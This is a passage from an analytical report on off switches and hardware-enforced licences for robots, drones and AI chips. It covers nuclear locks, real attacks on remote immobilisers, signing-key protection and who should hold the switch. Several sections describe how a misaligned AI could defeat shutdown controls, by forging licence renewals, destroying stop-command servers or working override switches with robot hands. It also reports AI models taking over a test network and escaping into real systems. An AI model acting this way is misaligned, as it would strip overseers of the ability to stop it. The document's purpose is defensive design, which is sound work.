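6. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
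7. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the operation it controls.

That operation can be very simple. Petrie's example is a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. If enough of these switches stop, the chip's results are useless. The blocks store no secrets, so an attacker who reads every transistor learns only a public key.

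The allowance measures work instead of time, so there is no clock to tamper with. If a block in a robot counted adjustments to the motor current, at 1,000 a second, a 16-hour licence would be 57.6 million adjustments. But if the count ran only while the robot moved, a thief who used it for an hour a day and otherwise left it on standby would get 16 days out of the same licence.

Starting from zero causes more trouble, because a robot with a new battery, or a drone fresh out of storage, could not move until it had contacted the holder. A drone with a 48-hour licence would need a block that stores its remaining allowance when the power is off and doesn't let anyone restore used hours. Antifuses, which Petrie describes for another purpose, would be suitable because a chip can write each one once and never erase it. A drone could use up one antifuse for every hour of its licence.

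The blocks would take up little of an AI chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate a whole block comes to about 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. The share that 10,000 blocks would take is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\%.$$

An attacker normally has the advantage in computer security, because the defender has to close every gap and the attacker needs only one. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this. Suppose an attacker can bypass a block without damaging the circuit around it 99.9 per cent of the time. A single block would be almost no protection. If there are 10,000 and the attacker has to succeed with all of them, the chance is

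$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

or about 1 in 22,000 for each chip.

This result holds only if the chip needs every block. At 99.9 per cent, the attacker would damage an average of only ten places per chip, and a chip that could work around twenty damaged places would nearly always still function. Petrie therefore wants auditors to confirm from the chip's layout that every data path runs through several blocks.

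The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently, which would be false if all 10,000 shared a design flaw, someone added a back door at the factory, or a thief stole the signing key. To guard against design flaws, Petrie proposes using different kinds of blocks. Some would use different signature methods, and others would use no cryptography, only a long list of secret bits that the holder also has.

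An attacker could physically bypass blocks by disturbing the chip's voltage at the moment of the check, or by cutting and rejoining its wiring with a focused ion beam. Petrie says that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the newest chips, and that placing each block's critical transistors right beside the circuit they control would make a slip more damaging.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget for a block that includes defences against such attacks. Petrie's main design stores no secrets, so it doesn't need the defences that protect them, but it would still need space for circuits that detect voltage attacks. The budget could grow, since even blocks four times as large would take up only 2 per cent of an H100. The more serious problem is that nobody has yet made one of these blocks or tested it against a physical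 attack.

### Where the check can sit in a robot

An AI chip does all its work inside one piece of silicon that is hard to replace, whereas a robot is an assembly of parts, many of which its owner can buy separately. The value of a check in a robot therefore depends on what it stops and how easily someone could replace the part containing it with one that has no check.

| Place | What a halt does | What an owner could replace |
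|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Stops the AI from giving orders | The computer, if the motors obey another one |
| Motor controllers | Stop the joints, whatever the main computer orders | The controller in every joint, perhaps 30 in a humanoid |
| Battery management | Cuts all power, or prevents recharging | The battery pack and its electronics |
| Weapon fuze | Keeps the warhead from exploding while the vehicle still moves | The fuze or the whole warhead |

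**The main computer** is a good place for the check if its AI chip is hard to obtain without one. But a thief who only wants a working body could unplug the computer and connect another. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, lists tampering with the commands sent to actuators as a separate threat. If the joints obey any properly formatted command, halting the main computer won't prevent another computer from moving them. Slowing the chip instead of halting it would also work poorly. Ansari describes a licensing scheme that cuts an unlicensed AI chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance, and a robot that used such a chip to balance would fall over.

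**Motor controllers** are the small computers that turn an order such as "bend the knee by ten degrees" into current in the motor. Every movement passes through one, so a hacked main computer can't bypass the check. This looks like the best of the four places to put the check in a humanoid, but the joints have to stop together. If the licence in one knee expires ten seconds before the others, the robot falls. The first controller whose licence is about to expire should therefore make the whole robot sit down.

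**Battery management**, the circuit that protects the cells and connects them to the robot, is the easiest of the four to defeat because batteries wear out and makers design them to be replaced. Cutting the power immediately would also make a flying drone fall. Blocking recharging instead would let the robot use its remaining charge to reach a safe place.

**The fuze** sets off a weapon's warhead, so a check there suits a drone whose licence might expire in flight. The check protects only that warhead, because a captor could fit a different one to the drone. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dedicated hardware inside autonomous weapons that would enforce the withdrawal of permission even without communications. This can work only if the weapon receives the withdrawal before it loses its link; otherwise, it stays armed until its licence expires.

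Petrie's arithmetic looks much worse on a motor controller, because the chip is so small. The microcontroller that Huber and colleagues used is a general-purpose chip, but a reasonable stand-in. It has 320 kilobytes of working memory, and this kind of memory normally takes six transistors per bit:

$$320 \times 1{,}024 \times 8 \times 6 \approx 15.7 \text{ million transistors}.$$

One security block would need about 0.25 per cent as many transistors as the memory. Its share of the whole chip would be lower, because the memory figure leaves out the processors and permanent storage. One block is therefore feasible, but 10,000 would need about 25 times as many transistors as the memory. On an H100, 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5 per cent of the transistors, while the same percentage here would cover only two. On a simpler controller with a tenth of the memory, one block would take up to 2.5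 per cent.

A humanoid with two blocks in each of its 30 joints would have 60 blocks. The attacker who bypasses 99.9 per cent of blocks would then unlock the whole robot 94 per cent of the time, and so would have the advantage again. Motor controllers also tend to be made with older methods that produce larger features, which are easier to edit with an ion beam. Few thieves would edit the controllers if they could buy 30 replacements without the check.

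Another approach is to concentrate protection on one processor. Ansari describes such a design for AI chips, in which a single processor sits in a sealed enclosure and erases its secrets, or blows tiny fuses, if someone breaks in. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it creates a single point of failure. In a robot, the enclosure could hold the main computer, which would attach a code to every order it sent to the joints, and the motor controllers would ignore orders without the code. A thief would then have to replace both the computer and the controllers. An honest owner whose enclosure broke would have to do the same, unless the maker was willing to pair a new enclosure with the existing controllers.

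How much of this is worth building depends on the attacker. Putting Huber and colleagues' watchdog licence on every motor controller should be enough to stop a distant hacker, or an AI that controls only the robot's software, but it doesn't stop a person with tools or a robot with capable hands. Ansari argues that it is enough if breaking the hardware costs companies and criminals more than obeying the rules, and if inspectors can see the damage when a state breaks it. That is a sensible standard for AI chips under a treaty, but evidence of tampering is little use to an army already under attack from its own captured drones.

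### How nuclear weapons are locked

The permissive action links that Zittrain cited are code locks on American nuclear weapons, and they are the longest-running example of locks built into weapons. Their original purpose was close to Zittrain's. The computer-security researcher Bellovin (2004) explains on a cryptography mailing list that the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies and wanted to station others near the West German border, where an invasion might quickly overrun them. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

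The detailed designs are secret, but the outline is public. The earliest locks were mechanical and opened with a combination. Later ones are switches inside the weapon that prevent it from arming until someone enters the right code. Newer types also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. The designers worried less about people guessing the code than about people bypassing the switch, so they buried the switch deep inside the weapon and made the weapon damage itself if anyone tampers with it, so that only the factory can repair it.

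This protection works partly because a nuclear weapon is so hard to rebuild. Its parts must act together with great precision, so if a captor damages them, the weapon will not produce a nuclear explosion. A robot's motor, by contrast, needs only current in the right sequence, which any suitable controller can supply.

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The department requires that, before the arming signals arrive, the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash.

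To meet these limits, designers enclose the critical parts in a barrier against stray electricity. Electricity can pass through the barrier only by way of two switches called stronglinks. Each stronglink lets it through only after receiving its own pattern of long and short pulses, and locks up if it receives any other. A person has to supply one pattern, which the weapon does not store. The other often comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's expected flight path. The designers also include weaklinks, which the weapon needs to detonate and which fail in a fire or crash before the stronglinks do. These features prevent accidents, while the permissive action link guards against unauthorised use.

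Adding a second stronglink makes a weapon less likely to arm by accident but more likely to fail when it is needed. If each stronglink wrongly opens in one accident out of 1,000 and the two fail independently, both will open in only one accident out of a million. But if each also sticks shut once in every 1,000 genuine orders, a weapon with two will fail about twice in 1,000 orders instead of once. That trade-off is worthwhile for a weapon that spends decades in storage. A robot that lifts patients every morning would be disabled by a stuck second lock far more often.

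A military that cares most about its weapons always working when ordered can also defeat a lock by choosing an easy code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman nuclear missiles, wrote that until 1977 the crews unlocked their missiles with the code 00000000, which they all knew. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military denied this claim, telling Congress that no code of eight zeros had ever been used to enable a Minuteman.

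Blair's documents are more convincing than the denial. According to a 1973 manual, the eight code switches normally stood at zero, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. By 1978 the launch centres had a new panel, and the checklist included a step for entering an unlock code. The claim that the switches stayed at zero during a launch rests on the missing step in the earlier checklist and on the crews' memories. But Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes removing the code from the launch centres and sending it with the launch order instead. Before that change, the crews held the code themselves, whatever its digits were, so the lock could not have stopped them from launching.

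People often tell this story about permissive action links, but Bellovin points out that the Minuteman lock controlled the missile, not the warhead, so the story doesn't show that the locks inside warheads had trivial codes. Bellovin adds in *When your security is too secure* (2025) that senior generals had resisted locks partly because they distrusted Kennedy and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. An older safeguard required two people to turn keys several metres apart, but launch officers had worked out how to turn both with a spoon and a piece of string.

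Bellovin says that real codes came in 1977, after Blair alerted Congress. Blair says that the Air Force wanted to save money by using fewer crews and to let one officer sleep during a shift, which required a substitute for two people watching each other. Either way, about fifteen years passed before the lock could restrain the people it was meant to restrain. An army that feared its robots would be stopped wrongly could weaken their licences in the same way, by giving every unit an emergency licence that never expires. No chip can prevent that, because the licence would be genuine.

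*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats permissive action links as evidence that a state can credibly lock some of its weapons. It adds that other countries would need a way to check that the state was not building replacements without the locks.

### What is available now and what needs new chips

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they are to use. The ratings are one author's reading of published work and concern data-centre chips, not robots, but they help estimate lead times.

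| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Export controls, inspections of data centres, cutting off cloud customers |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Registers of chips, locating chips by how quickly they answer a signal |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Off switches in chips, licences that hardware enforces |
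| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Chips that need several parties' approval before training an AI |

Most of the methods available now act on companies and buildings. Off switches inside chips are in the third group. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them, plus another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can demand changes to advanced chips because so few companies make them, but Ansari warns that this leverage could weaken by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Governments already have less leverage over motor controllers because many more factories can make them.

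The check could be built sooner in firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes time-limited licences for AI chips, enforced in either firmware or hardware. It notes that tamper-resistant hardware is more robust but will take longer to build. Some of the groundwork exists. Ansari notes that the H100 already checks its firmware for a valid signature at startup, although its protections were designed for customers sharing a cloud computer and do not protect the chip from physical attack.

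Robot makers may be able to build in checks sooner than chip makers. Microcontrollers with the protected area that Huber and colleagues rely on are already on sale, so a company designing a new motor controller could include an expiring licence without waiting for a new chip. Existing robots could get one through an update only if their controllers already have such an area, and the rest would need new boards. Checks that can withstand a well-equipped thief are further away. Even if humanoid sales stayed at the 50,000 a year forecast for 2026, makers would sell about 275,000 more before the earliest date Ansari's timetable gives for wide use of chips with off switches.

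## Protecting the switch from attack

If an off switch can stop every robot in a country, an attacker could use it to disrupt that country. In 2010 Anderson and Fuloria raised the same concern about smart electricity meters in *Who Controls the off Switch?*. Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of these meters, each with a remote off switch intended mainly for moving customers who had not paid onto a prepayment tariff. A hostile government could use the same switches to cut off the power.

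Applied to robots, the objection is that if one switch can stop every machine, an attacker only has to defeat that switch, and a capable attacker eventually will. The resulting mass shutdown could do more harm than the danger the switch was meant to guard against, in which case everyone would be safer without the switch.

### What an attacker would go after

Robots store only the public key, so attackers target the holder's signing key or the computer that uses it. What they gain depends on what the key signs.

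| What the attacker does | If the key signs stop commands | If the key signs licences |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the key | Can stop every machine at once | Can keep any machine running, including stolen ones |
| Destroys the key and its backups | Nobody can stop the machines | Every machine stops when its licence runs out |

An enemy who wants to paralyse a fleet would copy the key that signs stop commands or wreck the server that renews the machines' licences. Copying the licence key would not stop the machines, because the real holder's renewals would still arrive. A misaligned AI that wants its robots to keep running would copy the licence key to forge renewals, or wreck the server that sends stop commands. A fleet with both kinds of switch is open to both kinds of attack, so its holder should at least use different keys for stop commands and licence renewals.

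Attackers could halt robots that have no off switch by taking over the maker's update system. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which technicians had to repair by hand. The crash was an accident, but it showed that an update system can disable machines even when it wasn't designed as an off switch.

Only the risk that an off switch adds should count against it. The added risk may be small if the robot's maker can already reprogram it remotely, but it is most of the risk if the robot takes no remote updates.

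### How attackers have reached real switches

In 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. Their dealer could immobilise the cars over the internet if buyers fell behind on payments. Police accused a 20-year-old former employee of disabling the cars with an ex-colleague's password (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*). His own account had been closed when he left, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*.

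The dealer had taken the obvious precaution, but it didn't help. People first blamed a system failure, and the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Owners missed work and had to call tow trucks. But the device blocked the starter without shutting off a running engine, so it could not stop a car while someone was driving it.

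A far larger attack hit the satellite company Viasat in February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Intruders used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the network that managed the company's home modems, then sent the modems ordinary management commands that overwrote part of their memory. Tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe went offline, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept turning. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

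In August 2023 someone broadcast the Polish railways' emergency radio signal and stopped about 20 trains in the north-west of the country. The trains brake whenever they receive the signal, and nothing on board checks who sent it. Nobody was hurt, services resumed within hours, and police arrested two men. The system is old, but leaving out the check is reasonable where a wrongful stop causes an hour's delay and a failed stop can kill people. Railway staff who see a car on the line need to stop every train nearby without first proving who they are.

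Some commercial robots have had flaws that could let outsiders take control of them. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service that could have given an outsider access to more than 1,900 of the dogs. That September they published a flaw in the wireless set-up of newer Unitree models, including two humanoids. Every robot relied on the same built-in secret, so anyone who extracted it from one could take full control of others nearby, and a hijacked robot could infect the next. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems. Chinese media reported that researchers at a security contest in Shanghai that December hijacked a humanoid by talking to it, then used it to take over a second one that was offline.

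The attackers in these cases exploited someone else's password, a badly configured entry point, a signal that required no signature, and a secret shared by a whole product line. None of them had to break a digital signature. The claim that capable attackers will reach the switch is therefore understated, because fairly ordinary ones already have.

The evidence for the claim about harm is weaker. The Texan and Polish stops were a nuisance, and people reversed them within days or hours. The Viasat attack was worse, largely because its commands damaged the modems' memory and many customers needed new modems. An ordinary stop command should therefore never be able to erase the software that a machine needs to start again. Owners may want to erase that software if a weapon is captured, so weapons should have a separate erase command with its own key.

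### Comparing the two kinds of harm

An off switch is worth having if

$$p \times e \times H > q \times W.$$

Here $p$ is the yearly chance of an emergency that calls for the switch, $e$ is the chance that the switch then works, and $H$ is the harm it would prevent. The yearly chance that someone misuses the switch is $q$, and the harm from the wrongful stop is $W$.

Nobody has good figures for these, but invented ones show what matters. Take a fleet of 10,000 robots with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a hijacking that would do $100 million of damage, and a switch that works half the time. The switch saves an average of

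$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times \$100 \text{ million} = \$500{,}000 \text{ a year}.$$

If a wrongful stop costs $1,000 per robot, stopping the whole fleet costs $10 million. The switch is then worth having if the chance of misuse is below 5 per cent a year.

Now suppose that 100 such fleets, a million robots in all, share one signing key. The benefit rises a hundredfold, to $50 million a year. The harm of a wrongful stop rises faster, because there are no spare robots to borrow and too few technicians. If the harm is $10,000 per robot, the total is $10 billion, and the switch is worth having only if the chance of misuse stays below 0.5 per cent a year. That chance is probably higher than before, since a key to a million robots is worth much more effort to steal. A switch that makes sense for one company's fleet can therefore be too dangerous to share across a country.

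The terms also affect one another, because an attacker who can hijack a fleet may well be able to disable its off switch first. If that cuts the switch's chance of working from 50 to 5 per cent, the benefit falls by nine tenths. This possibility is the main reason to doubt that an off switch would stop a capable misaligned AI. But the harm avoided could be so large that even an unreliable switch would be worth its cost.

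An enemy who has found a way to trigger the switch can wait until a shutdown would do the most harm, as the Viasat attack shows, whereas an accident is likely to happen on an ordinary day. For a military fleet, $W$ should therefore be the harm from losing every machine in the first hour of a war.

### The dispute over chips

People have debated the same objection about AI chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe chips that slow down or stop working unless a regulator renews their licence. They warn that malicious people, or a misaligned AI, could use such a mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, causing heavy financial losses and sometimes putting human safety at risk. They think the mechanism may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and they would exempt consumer hardware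 from such controls.

Under that rule, most home robots would have no such switch. Each robot poses a small risk, but the combined risk from a maker's whole range may not be small, because an attacker who gets into one robot can sometimes get into all of them.

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects kill switches in chips altogether. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that a disabling mechanism wired into a chip is a flaw the owner can never remove, and a single point of failure that would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company's chips are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so disabling many of them at once could put lives at risk. NVIDIA compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is much like what the drivers in Austin had bought.

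The point about permanence is sound, since nobody can patch a circuit after it is made. But NVIDIA makes two comparisons that don't quite fit. One is to the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt messages while still letting the authorities read them. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze found in 1994, let users keep the government from reading their messages. The equivalent flaw in an off switch would let users block a legitimate shutdown, whereas NVIDIA's argument is about wrongful shutdowns.

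The other comparison is with the remote-wipe feature on phones, which NVIDIA accepts because the user controls it. This objection is about who should control the switch, and it doesn't address whether they could keep it secure. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to speak out, because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier over suspected backdoors in the chips it sells there.

Much of the dispute in Washington has been over the Chip Security Act, which doesn't require an off switch but would make exporters of advanced chips use some method of checking whether the chips have been diverted to forbidden destinations. One method is to measure how quickly a chip responds to a signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that researchers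 have demonstrated this on NVIDIA's H100. Newsroom America relays a report by MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that its tracking requirements were feasible.

In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, answers NVIDIA by saying that the bill's text explicitly forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so a chip maker could still add one by choice.

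The version of the bill that a House committee passed also lets the Commerce Department settle for periodic audits of the buyer's premises, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that predictable inspections give smugglers time to move the evidence. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirements.

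The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. NBC News reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in late March. In July its backers expected to attach it to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November negotiators were still working on the final text.

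On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, which committee members want in the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the Chip Security Act passes in its present form, it will create a way to locate chips but no new way to disable them. Locating them would still help whoever runs a licence scheme, who could refuse to renew the licence for a machine found in the wrong country.

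### What AI hackers change

The holder of a switch can no longer easily believe that only a few governments have the skill to break into a well-defended network, given the UK AI Security Institute's report *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. It then gave AI models a foothold at the edge of the network and told them to take over the research department's Windows systems.

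OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

The test was easier for the attacker than a real network would be. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the institute's caveats: OpenAI's models ran without their usual safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and one of Windows' password protections was off. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

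That last caveat makes the result less impressive as a measure of the models. But specialists built this network with great care and still missed a mistake in it, much as happened with Viasat's network, so a holder should assume that its own network contains one too.

Other evidence is more mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in tests with real software and hardware (Irregular, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). When AI models escaped into real systems during security tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).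 The former employee in Austin got in the same way.

Robots' own software is also exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, reports that researchers at the security firm Forescout used a specialised AI tool to find 99 flaws in the networking code of embedded devices in 90 hours. The researchers estimated that the work would otherwise have taken nine months.

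In the inequality, misuse of the switch becomes more likely and the switch becomes less likely to work when needed, which both count against having one. But hijackings of the robots also become more likely, which makes the switch more necessary. The balance depends on whether the holder can make the switch much harder to reach than the robots. The test results suggest that it could do this by keeping the key on a computer with no network connection. The models took over a network they could reach, without breaking the mathematics of digital signatures. The test did not include an offline key, and stealing one would take a different kind of attack. At $168 a try, a holder can also afford to use the same models to attack its own systems first.

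### Keeping the signing key safe

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder on the holder's network cannot copy a key from such a device, but may still be able to make it sign something. For stop commands, which are rare, the device can show each order on its own screen and sign only after someone presses a button. Approving licences this way is impractical. If 10,000 robots each replace a 48-hour licence every 24 hours, the device has to sign 10,000 renewals a day.

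The usual defence is a master key that stays offline. The factory stores the master public key in every robot. The private key is kept in a safe, on a computer that never connects to any network, with a copy in another building. Once a month, staff use it to sign a short numbered statement authorising a specific working key to issue licences until the end of the following month. A robot checks the statement against the master public key, then checks its licence against the working key.

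If someone steals the working key, staff open the safe and use the master key to sign a statement with a higher number, approving a new working key. Each robot rejects the old key as soon as it receives the new statement. Without a master key, staff would have to visit every robot. An attacker who can block the new statement can still use the stolen key until the old statement expires, which may take almost two months. Shorter approvals would narrow that gap, but staff would have to open the safe more often, and the fleet would eventually stop if nobody remembered to sign a month's approval.

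An offline backup can also protect against the destruction of a licence server. The holder could sign an emergency licence for each robot in advance, usable once and valid for 30 days, and keep these licences in the safe. After an attack, staff could send them out from any computer while they rebuilt the server. A thief who opened the safe would get a month's use of every robot, so the emergency licences need as much protection as the master key.

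### Limiting the damage from one key

Giving each batch of robots its own key is the most direct reply to the single-target argument. For the million robots in the earlier example, we can assume that any key has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year.

| | One key | 100 keys |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that each key can stop | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Average thefts a year | 0.01 | 1 |
| Harm from each theft | $10 billion | $10 million |
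| Average harm a year | $100 million | $10 million |

Thieves stop an average of 10,000 robots a year whether the switch uses a single key or separate keys. Separate keys reduce the harm because stopping 10,000 robots at once is a manageable problem, while stopping a million is a national emergency. The switch's benefit of $50 million a year exceeds the expected harm with separate keys, but not with a single key.

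The result depends on the thefts being independent. Someone who breaks into a server holding a hundred keys gets all of them, so the batches need separate computers, passwords and, ideally, staff. This separation is expensive and makes failed stops more likely, because halting the whole fleet requires every key to work. Requiring several holders to sign each order also makes one theft less dangerous.

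A limit on how many machines one order can stop is hard to enforce. If the signing device does the counting, anyone who copies the key can bypass the limit. The robots can't do the counting either, since each one receives only its own orders. But each robot can delay stopping, and a thief who has only the command key can't shorten the delay. Suppose every robot that receives a stop command announces it, waits for a random time of up to ten hours and then stops. After half an hour, about 5 per cent have stopped, or 500 out of 10,000. If staff notice by then and cancel the order with a different key, the other 9,500 keep working.

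A genuine order also takes ten hours, which is too slow if hackers are making the robots attack people. Designers cannot exempt orders to single robots from the delay, because a thief with the key could sign 10,000 of them. It is better to give each warehouse or hospital a key that immediately stops its own few dozen robots, and have the central key stop the whole fleet slowly. If hackers hijack robots at every site at the same time, every site then has to act, so staff at each one must be reachable at night.

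### Letting someone at the machine overrule it

As a last resort, a person beside a wrongly stopped robot should be able to restart it. A locked switch under a panel could let the robot run at reduced speed for 24 hours without a valid licence, perhaps three times before it needs a message from the holder. This helps most where a stop is most dangerous. For example, a carer could restart a lifting robot within a minute. Someone attacking over the internet could not turn 10,000 of these physical switches back off.

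The override would also give a thief three days' use of a stolen robot. That hardly matters for a home robot on a 14-day licence, but on an attack drone it would defeat the purpose of the switch, because a captor has as much access to the panel as the crew had. The drone's override would have to require a code that the crew carries separately and can destroy.

A robot with good hands could operate another robot's switch. To protect against a misaligned AI that controls many robots, the override needs to require something only a person has, such as a code that staff never type in front of a camera. Keeping that code off camera may be the hardest part of the scheme in a building full of robots.

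## Deciding who holds the switch

Storing an off switch's keys securely protects against theft, but not against misuse by the rightful holder. Someone who can disable an army's drones can demand something in return for leaving them on, and may never need to send the command. Everyone who relies on the machines must therefore trust whoever is chosen to hold the switch.

### Five candidates

| Holder | Dangers it helps with most | Danger it makes worse |
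|---|---|---|
| Owner | A malfunctioning robot; a foreign maker's access | Seizure of power, if the owner is the one seizing it |
| Manufacturer | A fault shared by a whole product line; a misaligned AI, if the maker notices | Outside control of the fleet |
| Military command | Captured weapons | Seizure of power by commanders |
| National government | Hijacked foreign-made fleets; a misaligned AI | Seizure of power by the government itself |
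| Supplying state | Captured weapons; a coup in the buyer's country | Outside control of the fleet |

The owner of a robot is usually the first to see it misbehave and bears the losses from any wrongful stop, so it has reason to use the switch carefully. If only the owner holds the switch, a foreign maker cannot stop the robot unless it still has access through software updates. But owner control is a poor defence against hackers who have already stolen the owner's passwords or an AI that runs its computers, and an owner planning a coup with its own robots won't switch them off.

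A manufacturer receives fault reports from every customer, so it can spot a defect that affects one robot in 10,000 long before any single owner could. It also knows the software best, which helps against a misaligned AI. But if the manufacturer holds the switch, whoever controls the manufacturer controls every fleet it has sold. Together, AGIBOT and Unitree could stop about three quarters of the humanoids shipped in early 2026.

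A military command knows which of its drones are missing and can act within minutes. It would also suffer most if its drones were wrongly disabled in battle. It is the worst choice to hold the switch if the danger is a coup, and it may be a poor choice if the danger is a misaligned AI, because a general who is winning with an AI-directed fleet has a motive to disbelieve warnings about the AI.

If a civilian regulator held the switch, it could halt a hijacked fleet without waiting for the owner and manufacturer to settle who was at fault. But a government could use the same switch to disable the tractors of protesting farmers.

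A supplying state is the natural holder of the switch for weapons that an enemy might capture, as happened with American tanks in Mosul. It could also use the switch to stop a client's army from overthrowing the client's government. But the buyer could not rely on the weapons in a war that the supplier opposed.

The holder of the switch needs to be outside the chain of command to guard against a coup, and inside the country to guard against foreign control. Only the civilian government meets both conditions, but giving it the switch offers no protection when the government is the threat. This is the main argument for dividing control among several holders.

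### Harvesters and trains

In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers emptied a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, in southern Ukraine, taking 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million. They moved some of them more than 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. A person familiar with the theft told CNN that the combine harvesters, worth about $300,000 each, would not start in Chechnya because someone had locked them remotely. The thieves were reportedly looking for experts to bypass the lock, and could still sell the machines for parts.

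This is close to the ideal use of a maker's switch, because the dealer, the manufacturer and the Ukrainian authorities all wanted the same thing, and a modern harvester does little without its computer. But the writer Cory Doctorow argued that a company that can lock a stolen tractor can lock any tractor, and so can a hacker who breaks into the company or a government that puts pressure on it. That August, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed that someone with a John Deere control unit on a workbench could take full control of the unit. A determined captor might therefore defeat the lock, which would still apply to honest farmers.

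In Poland, a train maker's interests diverged from the owner's. The regional railway Koleje Dolnośląskie hired an independent workshop to overhaul trains made by the Polish company Newag. In 2022, several of the trains would not move after the work, though the mechanics could find nothing wrong. The workshop brought in three hackers from the group Dragon Sector, who spent months studying the trains' software.

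Hackers who examined 29 trains made by Newag reported that some locked themselves after standing still for ten days, which happens when a train is in a workshop. Other versions of the software contained the map coordinates of rival workshops and locked a train that stayed too long in one of them. An undocumented sequence of button presses in the driver's cab released the lock. The hackers found code of this kind in 24 of the trains. Newag denies putting it there, has suggested that someone else tampered with the software, and has sued the hackers.

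Whoever wrote the code decided in advance when these trains would stop, so nobody had to send a command, and cutting the radio link would have made no difference. The railway found out only because skilled people reverse-engineered the software. If the hackers are right about who wrote it, the motive was to win repair work. A manufacturer is a bad choice to control the switch if it earns money when machines stop.

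### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic does not build weapons, but its dispute with the Pentagon is the fullest public argument so far over whether a supplier may keep any control over how a military uses its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which both sides accept.

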